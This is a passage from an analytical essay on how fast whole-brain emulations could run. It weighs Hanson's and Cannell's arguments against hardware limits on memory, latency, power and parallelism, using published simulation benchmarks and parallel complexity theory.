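Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with experience and to stop being competitive within a few subjective centuries, so one developer could not work indefinitely. Saved copies would help. *Em Software Engineering Bleg* (Hanson, 2014), a request for help from programmers, assumes that an employer could save a copy of an engineer who had just written a program and wake it years later to answer questions about the program or modify it. In the earlier argument about batching, Cannell's opponent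 relied on excellent documentation to help the mind remember old code, but a saved copy would not need to relearn anything.

### Slowing down to wait

Because running costs are proportional to speed, fast ems also have reason to pause while they wait. If the kilo-em in the 100-day project stayed at full speed during its ten days of waiting, the wait would use as much computing as 10,000 days of life at human speed, while the thinking would use only 90 days' worth. By pausing, the em could avoid nearly all the cost of the wait and pay only for storage. For a million-fold em, the same wait would use as much computing as ten million days of human-speed life, so pausing would matter even more.

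Pausing would also spare the em years of boredom, but anyone outside who needed the result would wait just as long.

Hanson expects hardware to be specialised for particular speeds, so an em that changed speed would often have to move to a different machine, which could take time and money. Short bursts of extra speed might be cheap if the hardware could absorb the heat. An em would probably pause for a ten-day simulation, but switching machines might not be worthwhile for a test that took a tenth of a second, even though the test would last more than a subjective day at a million-fold speedup.

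By contrast, Hanson thinks a worker might take leisure at high speed, enjoying a full subjective day of rest and returning to work two minutes later, so that colleagues wouldn't have to wait as long.

### From serial to parallel software

Computers are getting cheaper relative to programmers, so employers are willing to waste computing power to save programmers' time. Hanson assumes that this price trend would stop in an em economy. Ems run on computer hardware, so after an initial transition the cost of renting an em would fall about as fast as the cost of renting any other computer.

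He also assumes that hardware would get cheaper more quickly than it got faster. Suppose processors became ten times cheaper but no faster. For the same money, an em could then run a parallel program on ten times as many processors, or an employer could hire ten times as many ems, since emulating a brain is itself a highly parallel job. A serial program would cost less to run but take just as long, and spending more would not speed it up.

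*Variations* concludes that workplaces would gradually move from serial tools to parallel ones and to em minds. For instance, an em might think through a problem that a human would leave to a slow serial program. This trend does not depend on ems being fast. Speed adds a separate reason to avoid serial programs, because a fast em finds every remaining serial step slow from the first day. Hanson therefore expects limits on device speed to greatly reduce the use of inherently serial software.

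Hanson also expects cheap labour to change programming style. Programmers now use layers of abstraction that hide the machine's details, so they can write code quickly even if it runs less efficiently. He thinks that with em wages close to the cost of hardware, programmers would again put more emphasis on performance.

François-René Rideau, a programmer whose suggestions Hanson published with his request, agreed with Hanson about parallelism but not about abstraction. Rideau thought memory and parallel processors would cost almost nothing compared with emulating a brain, so fast ems would want languages that were both very abstract and very efficient on parallel machines. He likened these languages to APL, a terse language whose symbols act on whole tables of numbers at once, rather than to the much wordier Java.

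Rideau also expected some habits to return from the days of punched cards, when programmers handed in a stack of cards and came back later for the result. A careless mistake then wasted a whole run, and a fast em who made one would have waited a long subjective time for nothing. Ems would have computers check their programs in every way that could be done in parallel with writing or running them. They would also describe what a program should do and let the computer search a huge number of possible programs for one that did it. This is a good way to use many processors to reduce rounds of trial and error, provided that the computer can check whether a program is correct.

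Working with other people would remain slow. Rideau thought that even a simple change to a shared library could become as laborious for fast ems as agreeing on a standards document is for us. Each team would make its own changes, duplicating others' work, because waiting for everyone to accept a common version would take too long.

### What the programmers disputed

One programmer with more than 20 years' experience argued that nobody would use an em to write software, because the discoveries needed to build an em would also make it possible to build specialised AI for the job. The programmer compared asking how ems would write software to asking how much hay a horseless carriage needs. Hanson avoids this problem by assuming that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. His picture of em programmers depends heavily on this assumption, which he based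 on the rate of progress he saw when he wrote the book.

Hanson suggested that ems would have little interest in programming methods designed to help weak programmers. A commenter replied that abstraction makes a problem less complex for everyone, and that brilliant programmers would use their ability to write more complicated software. This seems right for large systems, since even a very capable em has a human-sized working memory. This argument supports Rideau's combination of abstraction and efficiency over a simple return to low-level code.

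Hanson also proposed that ems would run automated type checking in parallel or not at all. Type checking looks for mistakes such as adding a number to a name. The same commenter found this proposal strange, because compiling even a very large program takes billions of times less computing than simulating a brain. The commenter said that Google recompiles its entire codebase every few seconds.

The objection is persuasive about cost. At the coarse end of Sandberg and Bostrom's range, an em at human speed needs 10^18 operations a second, a hundred million times what a processor core provides at ten billion a second. An em would therefore have no reason to skip a type check to save the rent on a few cores. But however little the check costs, the em still has to wait for the answer. If Google's machines take three seconds, the subjective wait is 50 minutes for a kilo-em and about five weeks for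 a million-fold em.

How far that wait could shrink depends on whether the tools are inherently serial. Some people had told Hanson that compilers and debuggers were. A commenter who knew compilers in detail disagreed and said that for most programming languages they are not, and that the exceptions exist for bad reasons. Many tools are serial only because making them parallel takes work, which a fast em would have plenty of time to do. Debuggers are harder to improve on their own because, as the same commenter pointed out, a debugger can be exactly as parallel as the program it examines. An em that inherited a serial program would have to wait for it to run each time it looked for a bug.

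## Whether parallel hardware could run a brain a million times faster

Cannell took a million-fold speedup for granted, and Hanson thought ems could run about that fast before speed became disproportionately expensive. But the fastest full-size digital simulation of even a small patch of cortex runs only about 20 times faster than living tissue, and a recent model of the whole human brain ran 120 times slower than a real one. Reaching a million-fold speedup depends on how few machine steps it takes to reproduce a neuron's behavior and how quickly a machine can move data among billions of neurons.

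### Many slow neurons and few steps

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made what became known as the 100-step argument. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and a person can recognise a face or a word in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain therefore has time for only about a hundred steps in a row, so it has to do everything else in parallel.

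The chain of neural steps stays short no matter how many neurons there are, which supports Hanson's assumption that extra processors would speed up an emulated mind.

An em running a million times faster would have to recognise the face in about half a microsecond, which leaves 5 nanoseconds for each of the hundred steps. A 3 GHz processor ticks 15 times in 5 nanoseconds. But these are neural steps, and a computer usually needs many ticks to reproduce one. It has to collect the incoming spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send one another), look up the strength of each synapse they reach, add up their effects and work out whether the neuron fires.

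### Hanson's derivation

In *Scales*, Hanson derives a million-fold speedup in two ways. The first compares signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. Electronic signals are therefore 1.25 million times faster than the fastest nerve signals and 300 million times faster than the slowest. If only signal delays limit an em's speed, brain-sized hardware could run it at least a million times faster than a human, and smaller hardware could run it faster still.

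The second compares response times. A real neuron seems to take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second, roughly ten billion times faster. If a parallel program could compute whether a neuron fires in 10,000 of these circuit cycles, the em would run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson thinks this is feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough, because quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles.

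The second calculation uses the switching time of a record-breaking circuit, which is much shorter than a processor's tick. During one tick, a signal has to pass through a whole chain of transistors and settle. At 3 GHz a tick lasts a third of a nanosecond, over 200 times as long as Hanson's switching time. The general formula is

speedup = neural response time / (number of ticks × length of a tick).

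If a program takes 10,000 clock ticks to emulate 20 milliseconds of brain activity, a 3 GHz processor would run it 6,000 times faster than the brain. To reach a million at the same clock speed, the program would have to finish in 60 ticks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar estimate in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They allow 1,000 operations for each spike of a neuron that fires a hundred times a second, and conclude that existing hardware could run human-quality thought 10,000 times faster. Both estimates depend on a guess about the number of ticks, and neither includes the time needed to fetch or send data.

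### A time step in a tenth of a nanosecond

*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of attempts to speed up a standard model of a small piece of cortex. Simulators that advance this model in fixed steps have to update every neuron at least once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At a million-fold speedup, each step would have to finish within 0.1 nanoseconds, which is a third of one clock tick at 3 GHz. Light travels only 3 centimetres in that time.

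If f is the clock rate, d is the brain time that each step covers and k is the number of ticks the computer needs for a step, then

speedup = f × d / k.

If a program needs k clock ticks to simulate each 0.1-millisecond step of brain activity, a 3 GHz clock gives a speedup of 300,000/k. A program that needed only one tick per step would still fall short of a million, and one that needed 100 ticks would reach 3,000. Adding processors can reduce k only until the remaining operations have to run one after another.

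Longer steps would help, since a one-millisecond step would leave three clock ticks instead of a third of one, but they reduce accuracy. Engineers at Manchester designed SpiNNaker, a computer made of very many simple processors, to run brain models in real time with one-millisecond steps. The standard cortex model turned out to need 0.1-millisecond steps, and SpiNNaker first ran it 20 times slower than real time.

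A program could also update a neuron only when a spike arrives, using a formula to skip the time between spikes. That works for simple neuron models, but the gaps are short. A neuron with a few thousand incoming synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, receives a spike every 0.2 to 5 milliseconds on average. In a million-fold em, those gaps would last from less than one tick to about 15 ticks.

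The most radical option is to abandon steps and build an analogue circuit for each neuron, with voltages that rise and fall as the neuron's do.

Distance is less of a problem than it seems from the 3-centimetre figure, because signals in a living brain are slow too. The fastest nerve signal travels 1.2 centimetres in 0.1 milliseconds, while an electronic signal travels 1.5 centimetres in 0.1 nanoseconds, a millionth of the time. A machine the size of a brain could therefore just about deliver its signals on time, but a machine ten times as wide would limit the fastest connections to about 125,000 times their natural speed.

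### Reading the synapses

A LessWrong commenter checked the 10,000-fold estimate against NVIDIA's H100 GPU. The commenter imagined 7,000 neurons, each connected to all the others, and estimated that the GPU would need a millisecond to calculate one round of spikes. Neurons take about ten milliseconds, so the GPU would be only about ten times faster.

The commenter overstated the arithmetic by using the amount of work needed to multiply two 7,000-by-7,000 tables of numbers. A round of spikes requires multiplying one such table by a single list of 7,000 numbers, which is 7,000 times less work and would take about a seventh of a microsecond. However, the GPU would also have to read 49 million synapse strengths from its memory, which would take around 30 microseconds at two bytes each and about three trillion bytes per second. The GPU would be some 300 times faster than the neurons and would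 spend nearly all its time fetching data.

Schons calls this the memory wall and considers it the main computational bottleneck for brain models. He estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 20,000 GPUs, which would spend most of their time moving data. The largest recent simulation shows the same imbalance. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model of 86 billion neurons on 18,432 nodes (separate computers joined by a network) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They sustained 24 million billion arithmetic operations per second, about 1% of the nodes' peak rate.

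One can estimate what a million-fold speedup would require by counting how often synapses carry a signal. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies an estimated 180 to 320 trillion synapses by an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and gets 18 to 640 trillion synaptic events per second. An em running a million times faster would need a million times as many. If each event meant reading just four bytes, the machine would have to read 400 to 14,000 times as much data per second as all of LineShine's fast memory can supply.

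More memory chips could provide this throughput, since each could serve a different set of neurons. But they would make the machine larger, so signals would take longer to cross it.

### Cannell's memristor brain

Cannell's design avoids the memory wall by storing each synapse's strength in the same component that performs the synapse's computation. It would use about 10^14 memristors, one per synapse. He noted that chips in 2010 already had parts about as small as the brain's. He expected memristors to compete with flash memory on price, so a couple of hundred terabytes' worth might cost about $200,000. HP hoped to sell memristors by 2013 but missed that date.

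One commenter doubted that a memristor copies a synapse well enough. A memristor might behave like a synapse that is already connected at both ends, but a real synapse grows towards its target, and the brain does part of its computing by determining which neurons connect. A memristor brain would need some way to change its wiring, or at least to reroute signals, which would add delay.

Cannell thought the wiring between brain regions would be the main difficulty, but he gives two quite different estimates of how much data it carries. His original post estimates around 100 gigabits per second, which would become 100 petabits (10^17 bits) per second at a million-fold speedup. In a later comment, he assumes 20 billion neurons in the cortex, with 5% of connections running between regions and about one spike per second. This gives roughly a gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second, about a twelfth of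 the first estimate.

In the post he hoped that optical connections, then under development at IBM and Intel, would make a million-fold speedup possible. In the comment he was more cautious, putting the maximum at 100 to 1,000 with the fastest network links of the day. A speedup of 1,000 would need a terabyte per second of bandwidth, which he thought a few hundred computers could manage over those links.

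Networks have since improved. Each LineShine node can send 1.6 terabits per second, so the whole machine can send 36 petabits per second. That is more than four times what Cannell's lower estimate requires at a million-fold speedup, and about a third of what his higher one requires. But the messages that carry spikes are too small to use most of this capacity. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, the average message contains only 357 bytes, and messages of that size would use about 4% of a link's capacity. The team got around this by bundling messages that were going the same way.

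Latency sets a harder limit. A message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop across LineShine's network, which would feel like about a second to an em running a million times faster than a human. If two nodes had to exchange spikes after every 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time, the hop alone would limit the em to 93 times human speed.

Most spikes, however, don't have to arrive by the next step. In the LineShine model, the average connection has a delay of 76 steps because real nerve fibres are slow. The program uses that time to send the spike while it calculates other things. If each step covers 0.1 milliseconds, the hop between nodes would fit within the average delay at a speedup of about 7,000. A designer would have to keep the connections with the shortest delays inside a single node. Cannell's range of 100 to 1,000 therefore still seems reasonable for computers joined by a network,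 and a much faster em would need more tightly packed hardware.

### Power and heat

A human brain uses about 20 watts. If a machine were as efficient as a brain, an em running a million times faster than a human would need 20 megawatts, which a large data centre could supply. Cannell's guess of one megawatt is equivalent to one watt per brain at human speed, so his machine would have to be 20 times as efficient as a brain.

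Existing machines are far less efficient. Senk and colleagues compare them by the energy used each time a signal passes through a synapse. Biology uses between 19 and 760 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). The most efficient digital machine in their review, a cluster of 35 chips called neuroAIx, uses 48 nanojoules, at least 60,000 times as much as biology. BrainScaleS-1, an analogue machine from Heidelberg, uses up to 12 nanojoules. Multiplying these figures by AI Impacts' range for synaptic events per second gives a rough estimate of the power a whole human brain would need.

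| Efficiency of | At human speed | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living brain | 20 W | 20 kW | 20 MW |
| BrainScaleS-1 | 0.2–7.7 MW | 0.2–7.7 GW | 0.2–7.7 TW |
| neuroAIx | 0.9–31 MW | 0.9–31 GW | 0.9–31 TW |

The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. A million-fold em on neuroAIx hardware would use between a quarter of that and nine times that. Even a thousand-fold em would need at least one large power station. The true figures could be higher, because both machines were simulating very simple neurons.

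Faster hardware also tends to use more energy for the same work. According to *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), a large GPU ran the standard cortex model at half real-time speed and used 0.47 microjoules per synaptic event. A small low-power GPU used 0.3 microjoules per event but ran 25 times slower than real time.

Efficiency will probably improve, though nobody knows how far. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) generated 100,000 possible histories of the technology by drawing the unknown quantities at random. In most of them, the first emulation used far more energy than a living brain, and in some it used more than the world's electricity production. After about 2050, Sandberg's efficiency trends begin to run into the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Cooling the computer from room temperature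 to 3 degrees above absolute zero lowers that limit only a hundredfold, and the refrigerator uses energy too.

Physics may still allow a million-fold speedup at fairly low power. One LessWrong commenter estimated that sending signals along wires in a brain running a million times faster would take at least about 16 kilowatts, assuming that each spike travels one centimetre. The estimate leaves out the neurons' own computing, and a real neuron sends each spike along many branches, so a practical machine would need much more.

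Heat is a separate problem because the machine has to be compact. Twenty megawatts in the volume of a brain would be around 150 times the power density of a nuclear reactor core. Another commenter estimated that silicon chips already run at about 10,000 times the brain's power density. At that density, a million-fold em with the brain's efficiency would need a machine with 100 times the brain's volume and 4.6 times its width. By Hanson's comparison of signal speeds, the fastest connections could then run only about 270,000 times faster than in a living brain. A more efficient machine could be smaller, but at present efficiency it would be enormously larger.

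### How fast brain models run today

Neuroscientists describe a simulation's speed by its real-time factor, which is computing time divided by simulated time. A factor of 20 means one second of brain activity takes 20 seconds to compute. A kilo-em would have a factor of 0.001, and a million-fold em 0.000001.

Most of the speed records involve the standard cortex model, which represents all the neurons under about one square millimetre of cortical surface. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) gives its size as about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. When the model appeared in 2014, one second of its activity took several minutes to compute. Several groups then competed to run it faster on CPUs, GPUs, FPGAs (chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture) and neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the structure of the brain.

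The first six rows of the table show results that Senk and colleagues report for this model. The seventh row is for a reduced version of it, and the remaining rows are for different, larger models.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 CPU servers, 2018 | 80,000 | 300 million | 2.5 | 9.9 µJ |
| SpiNNaker, 2019 | 80,000 | 300 million | 1 | 0.60 µJ |
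| 2 CPU servers, 2022 | 80,000 | 300 million | 0.53 | 0.48 µJ |
| 345 FPGA nodes, 2022 | 80,000 | 300 million | 0.25 | 0.28 µJ |
| 1 gaming GPU, 2023 | 80,000 | 300 million | 0.27 | 0.074 µJ |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs, 2023 | 80,000 | 300 million | 0.05 | 0.048 µJ |
| BrainScaleS-1, 1 wafer, 2025 | under 196,000 | up to 43 million | 0.0001 | under 0.012 µJ |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | up to 32 | – |
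| JUQUEEN supercomputer, by 2018 | 520 million | 5.8 trillion | 1,710 | – |
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 120 | – |
| CerebroSim on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | – | – |

The CerebroSim team reports about 2,900 seconds of computing but not how much brain activity was simulated in that time, so the simulation's speed relative to a biological brain is unknown. Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes plans to run a comparable model on JUPITER, a German supercomputer, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, the same numbers as in the human cortex.

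BrainScaleS-1 is the best evidence that very high speeds are physically possible. Each neuron has its own analogue circuit, whose voltage changes as a neuron's does but 10,000 times faster, with no time steps to compute. The machine fits on a single silicon wafer made with an old process, and newer processes might improve on it. But the wafer has only 43 million synapses, about a seventh of what the standard model needs, so the researchers had to shrink the model and change how its synapses work. By AI Impacts' count, a human brain would need at least four million such wafers, and signals would have to travel between them.

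Conventional machines have much less room to improve. At 100 times real time, a simulation step covering 0.1 milliseconds must finish in one microsecond. A modern network link would use half of that time to deliver a message, and an older one takes 5 microseconds. GPUs also take time to launch each task. One leading GPU program launches four tasks in every step, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so the program can't get far beyond ten times real time. Senk and colleagues think custom digital hardware could plausibly reach 100 times real time.

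Researchers want that speed because batching often doesn't help them. What they try next depends on the previous result, as in the argument over Cannell's post.

### Why small models run faster

The small models run faster partly because each core simulates fewer neurons. A single CPU server can run the standard model faster than real time, with each core handling about 700 neurons. In CerebroSim, each core handles about 7,700. The human-scale model would need more than 120 million cores to reach 700 neurons per core, and the team used 11 million.

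The cores of a large machine also have to exchange spikes over longer distances, through a network that a model on a single GPU doesn't need. *Real-time cortical simulations* (Simula, Pastorelli and colleagues, 2018) found that low-latency connections were important for both speed and energy use as cortical simulations approached real time.

In the LineShine experiments, the whole-brain model ran about 3.8 times faster on four times as many nodes. A model of half the brain had nearly the same gain when it went from 2,304 nodes to 9,216. But doubling the nodes again, to 18,432, made it only about 1.5 times faster, because each node had too little computing left to cover the time spent on communication. Adding processors would eventually stop helping the whole-brain model too, but these figures don't show whether that would happen before or after the model reached human speed.

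The mouse model differs from the others in size, and it is also much more detailed. It represents nearly ten million neurons in 86 brain regions, according to UEC (2025), a Tokyo university involved in the project. Most of the other models treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, while the mouse model treats each one as a tree of connected compartments, as *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) explains. Each neuron therefore takes far more computing to simulate. An em might need that much detail or more.

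### What the fast models leave out

An em would have to remember and learn, but the fastest models have fixed synapses. The standard cortex model draws its connections at random according to measured averages. Its behaviour hardly changes if all the synapse strengths in a group are replaced with their average, and some programs do this to save memory. CerebroSim can run without storing individual synapses at all. When a neuron fires, the program can recreate its connections from a random-number formula that always produces the same connections for the same neuron. In a test on part of the model, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 22% of the original.

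Nobody could compress a particular person's brain this way, because her memories depend on which synapses she has and how strong they are. The machine would have to store all her synapses and keep changing them as she learned. Senk and colleagues warn that including learning will make even small models run slower than their current speed records, and that researchers still can't study learning in larger models.

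The human-scale model from Fudan University also reduced the computation needed by using about 600 synapses per neuron, a tenth to a fifth as many as in a real brain. The mouse model has detailed neurons but no learning, no neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions) and no detailed sensory input, according to *fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*.

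An em might not need much of this biological detail, as Cannell believed. He compared detailed brain models to simulating a computer chip molecule by molecule, when one only needs a new circuit that does the same job. His opponent replied that engineers can ignore the molecules in a chip because they designed it that way, whereas neurons evolved to work, with no pressure to stay simple. If Cannell is right, an em could be much faster than the detailed models, but it would still need learning and individual synapses, which most of the simulations that set speed records leave out.

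### Would the first emulations have speed to spare?

If the first em barely ran at human speed, fast minds would have to wait for better hardware. Sandberg thinks this depends on which technology arrives last. In 56% of his scenarios, computing power arrives last, so the first emulation appears as soon as somebody can afford to run it, perhaps for as much as a billion dollars, and there is no surplus computing power. In most of the others, neuroscience arrives last, and plenty of cheap computing is already available. Sandberg measures the surplus by how many human-speed emulations a million dollars would buy. In scenarios without a hardware bottleneck, that number is often below 1,000 but sometimes reaches billions. He acknowledges that these results depend on his own guesses about the inputs.

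Surplus computing power would make it possible to run many emulations, but it would not necessarily make any one of them fast. Sandberg notes that an emulation's speed would depend on how far the work of emulating a brain could be divided across the available hardware, and LessWrong commenters disagreed about this.

One commenter proposed dividing the brain into a million cubes and simulating each on its own machine. Nerve signals are slow and have to pass through neighbouring cubes to reach distant ones, so each machine would need to exchange data only with its six neighbours. The commenter guessed that a million machines would run the em about 500,000 times faster than one machine.

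Another commenter expected communication to limit the speedup much sooner, because neurons have so many connections that every machine might need data from most of the brain at every step. In their example, a human-speed em needs 10 units of computing and 1 unit of data per second, and a machine can supply 10 of each. Two machines can double the speed, but each then needs all the data twice as fast, so together they need 4 units of data per second. The commenter concluded that the em could run at no more than about three times human speed. That limit holds if all the machines share one connection, but if each has its own, the same arithmetic gives a limit of ten times human speed.

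After hearing about the cubes, this commenter agreed that the slowness of nerve signals would reduce the problem, but said it would not remove it. Smaller cubes have more surface for their volume, so more signals have to cross between machines. A million cubes would each be a hundredth as wide as the brain, and together they would have a hundred times the surface of a single cube of the brain's size.

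The measured speeds suggest that the 500,000 would be a speedup over a single machine rather than over a biological brain. Each of the million cubes would be about a millimetre wide and contain some 86,000 neurons, almost as many as the standard cortex model. The best digital hardware, neuroAIx, runs that model at 20 times real time. Even if the cubes exchanged signals without any delay, a million copies of neuroAIx, with 35 million chips in all, would run a brain only about 20 times faster than biology. That could easily be 500,000 times faster than a single machine, which would run a whole brain extremely slowly.

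A third commenter doubted that adding processors would speed up the first em. The proposer had assumed it would run on something like a data centre with 100,000 processors, each handling nearly a million neurons, so that adding more would speed up the em almost in proportion. The commenter thought an em would more likely run on neuromorphic hardware that already had a separate unit for each neuron. A rack system built from 768 of Intel's Loihi chips has about 100 million of these units. Once every neuron has its own unit, the brain can't easily be divided any further, and extra hardware is useful only for running more brains. The proposer had not known that such parallel hardware existed and became much less sure that the first em could be sped up.

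I think the sceptic is right that adding processors would help little if the hardware already had a circuit for every neuron. But such hardware might already be fast, as BrainScaleS-1 is. An em could then run well above human speed from the start, if the builders could connect millions of wafers and pay for the electricity.

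## How far more processors can shorten a computation

The LessWrong commenter who answered Cannell claimed that most scientific problems suit parallel machines, and nearly every large scientific computation does contain plenty of work that processors can share. But many of these computations also contain a long chain of steps that must happen in order. For an em that runs a million times faster than a human, adding processors would therefore shorten the wait for results less than this claim suggests.

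### Work and span

Computer scientists describe a parallel computation with two numbers. The work, W, is the total number of steps. The span, D, is the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. If each step takes one unit of time, a single processor finishes in W units. With p processors, the computation takes at least W/p units, because each processor does one step at a time, and at least D units, however large p is.

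In 1974 Richard Brent showed that a simple schedule comes close to these limits:

time on p processors ≤ W/p + D.

We can see why by sorting the steps into D rounds, so that each step depends only on steps in earlier rounds. If a round contains w steps, p processors finish it in at most w/p + 1 ticks, where the extra tick covers a last batch too small to occupy every processor. All D rounds together therefore take at most W/p + D ticks. Since the best possible time is at least W/p and at least D, this schedule never takes more than twice the best possible time.

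Adding a million numbers is a simple example. A serial program keeps a running total and does 999,999 additions, each of which needs the previous total. A parallel program adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number of items, so only one is left after 20 rounds, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The work is still 999,999 additions, but the span falls from 999,999 to 20. To finish in 20 steps, the program needs 500,000 processors for the first round, most of which are idle later. With only 1,000 processors, it needs at most 1,020 steps.

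At 1 GHz, with one step per tick, a step lasts a nanosecond, which feels like a millisecond to an em running a million times faster than a human. The em would wait 17 subjective minutes for the running total, about a second for the sum on 1,000 processors, and a fiftieth of a second for the sum on half a million. The numbers and the answer are the same in all three cases, so the running total's long chain of steps comes from the method rather than the problem.

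### What a million processors would do for a million-fold em

A larger computation might have a work of 10^15 steps and a span of 10^6, and run on 1 GHz processors that do one step per tick. The table gives the waits that follow from Brent's bound.

| Processors | Calendar time | Subjective time for a million-fold em |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 days | 31,700 years |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 32 years |
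| 1 million | 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 billion | 2 milliseconds | 33 minutes |
| Unlimited | 1 millisecond | 17 minutes |

With a million processors, the em waits 11.6 subjective days, just as long as a human would wait for a single processor. This is the best case for Cannell's opponent, because the extra hardware has cancelled out the whole of the em's disadvantage. (A human who borrowed the million processors would have the answer in a second.)

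The ratio W/D is the largest speedup that any number of processors can provide. Here it is a billion, and adding more than a billion processors at most halves the wait. An em that runs n times faster than a human can match the human's wait on a single processor only if it has about n processors and W/D is well above n. If 10^12 of the same 10^15 steps had to run one after another, W/D would be only 1,000, and the em would wait at least 32 subjective years however many processors it had. The span sets the shortest possible wait, and the work only determines how many processors the em needs to get near it.

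### Larger problems in the same time

Amdahl's law assumes that the problem stays the same size. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with bigger computers usually solve bigger problems. Let s be the share of the running time on the parallel machine that goes to serial work. Compared with one processor doing the same enlarged problem, the speedup is

S = s + (1 - s)p.

Suppose a run takes 100 seconds on 1,000 processors, of which 5 seconds are serial. A single processor would need 5 seconds for the serial part and 95,000 seconds for the rest, so the speedup is about 950. Amdahl's law gave only 19.6 for 1,000 processors and a program that was 5% serial. The two results are consistent because the 5% in Amdahl's law is a share of the single-processor run, while the 5% here is a share of the much shorter parallel run.

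Under Gustafson's law, more processors can give the em a more detailed answer, but it still waits 100 seconds for it, which is more than three subjective years. In *ParSplice*, a commentary on simulating atoms, Swinburne (2024) distinguishes two ways a program can benefit from twice as many processors. Weak scaling means solving a problem twice as large in the same time, and strong scaling means solving the same problem in half the time. A fast em mostly needs strong scaling, which is much harder to get.

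A recent climate model shows how well weak scaling can work. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, land and carbon cycle on a global grid with cells 1.25 km wide. A 10 km version had one sixty-fourth as many cells and ran on one sixty-fourth as many chips. The larger version ran about 90% as fast as the smaller one.

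In that test, however, both versions advanced the atmosphere in 10-second steps. The 10 km model normally takes 75-second steps, and only the finer grid requires shorter ones. Using extra processors to refine a simulation therefore often also increases the number of steps that must run one after another, in this case by a factor of 7.5.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) accepts that Gustafson's argument holds for some software but doubts that most programs will avoid serial bottlenecks. It gives the example of MapReduce, a method of dividing a large data-processing job among many machines, where even so the work becomes nearly serial as the final stage ends.

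### Problems that may have no short method

Computer scientists suspect that some problems have no short-span method. If they are right, an em could not find one for those problems even with centuries to think.

Computer scientists count a problem as highly parallel if some method solves it with a span that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n and a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, where n is the size of the problem. Stephen Cook named this class NC, for "Nick's class", after Nick Pippenger. It includes adding, sorting, multiplying matrices and solving systems of linear equations. For a million items, the base-2 log is about 20, so a span that grows as its square would be a few hundred steps, or a few thousand if each round takes several steps.

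The class P contains every problem that a single processor can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. Every problem in NC is also in P. Most computer scientists believe that P also contains problems outside NC, but nobody has proved it. The P-complete problems are the candidates, because a short-span method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in P.

The standard example is circuit evaluation, which means finding a circuit's output from a diagram of its logic gates and the values of its inputs. One processor can work through the gates in order. Many processors can evaluate gates side by side when those gates don't depend on one another, but a chain of a million gates still takes a million steps. A computer running a program is a circuit that passes its state through the same gates at every tick, so a general shortcut through deep circuits would also speed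 up almost any serial program, including the ones a fast em would otherwise have to wait for.

The theory is only a rough guide for a working scientist. A method can qualify for NC while requiring n^3 processors, which for a million items is 10^18. P-completeness describes the worst case, so useful speedups may still be possible in ordinary cases. For example, linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints, is P-complete. Yet interior-point methods usually solve it in a few dozen rounds of linear algebra that divides well among processors.

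The National Research Council lists the simplex method as suited to serial machines and interior-point methods as its parallel counterpart. Most programs for ordinary computers use the serial-friendly algorithm, so the council warns that failure to parallelise such a program is weak evidence that the problem itself is serial. The council places image processing and graphics, which divide easily, at one extreme and programs whose next step depends on a changing internal state at the other. A large and growing collection of programs lies in between, with parallelism that is irregular and hard to extract. The survey covers software in general, but it only partly supports the claim that most problems suit parallel machines.

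### Distance, communication and memory

Brent's bound assumes that any processor can use any other processor's result on the next tick, but real processors have to send each other messages. A hop across LineShine's network takes just over a microsecond, or more than a thousand ticks at 1 GHz. If a million numbers sat on a million separate nodes, 20 rounds of addition would take at least 21 microseconds instead of 20 nanoseconds. A thousand nodes with a thousand numbers each would need one microsecond to add their own numbers and about 11 for the ten rounds of messages that combine the totals. The smaller machine would therefore finish in about 12 microseconds, almost twice as fast as the larger one.

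Leslie Valiant's bulk synchronous parallel model, published in 1990, includes the missing costs. It divides a program into rounds of computing and communication, and estimates the time for each as

time = w + gh + l,

where w is the longest computation on any processor, h is the largest number of messages that any processor sends or receives, g is the time per message, and l is the time it takes to make sure that everyone has finished. Suppose that all 10^6 steps in the earlier computation's span end with an exchange that takes a microsecond. An unlimited number of processors would then take a full second instead of a millisecond, and the em would wait 11.6 subjective days instead of 17 minutes.

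Better networks can reduce l, but the machine's size sets a minimum. A billion processors that take up a cubic centimetre each would fill a cube 10 metres wide, and light needs 33 nanoseconds to cross it. A million steps that each required a signal from one side to the other would take at least 33 milliseconds, or about nine subjective hours. Programmers can avoid most of these long-distance signals when each part of a problem affects only its neighbours, but not when every step needs a total over the whole machine.

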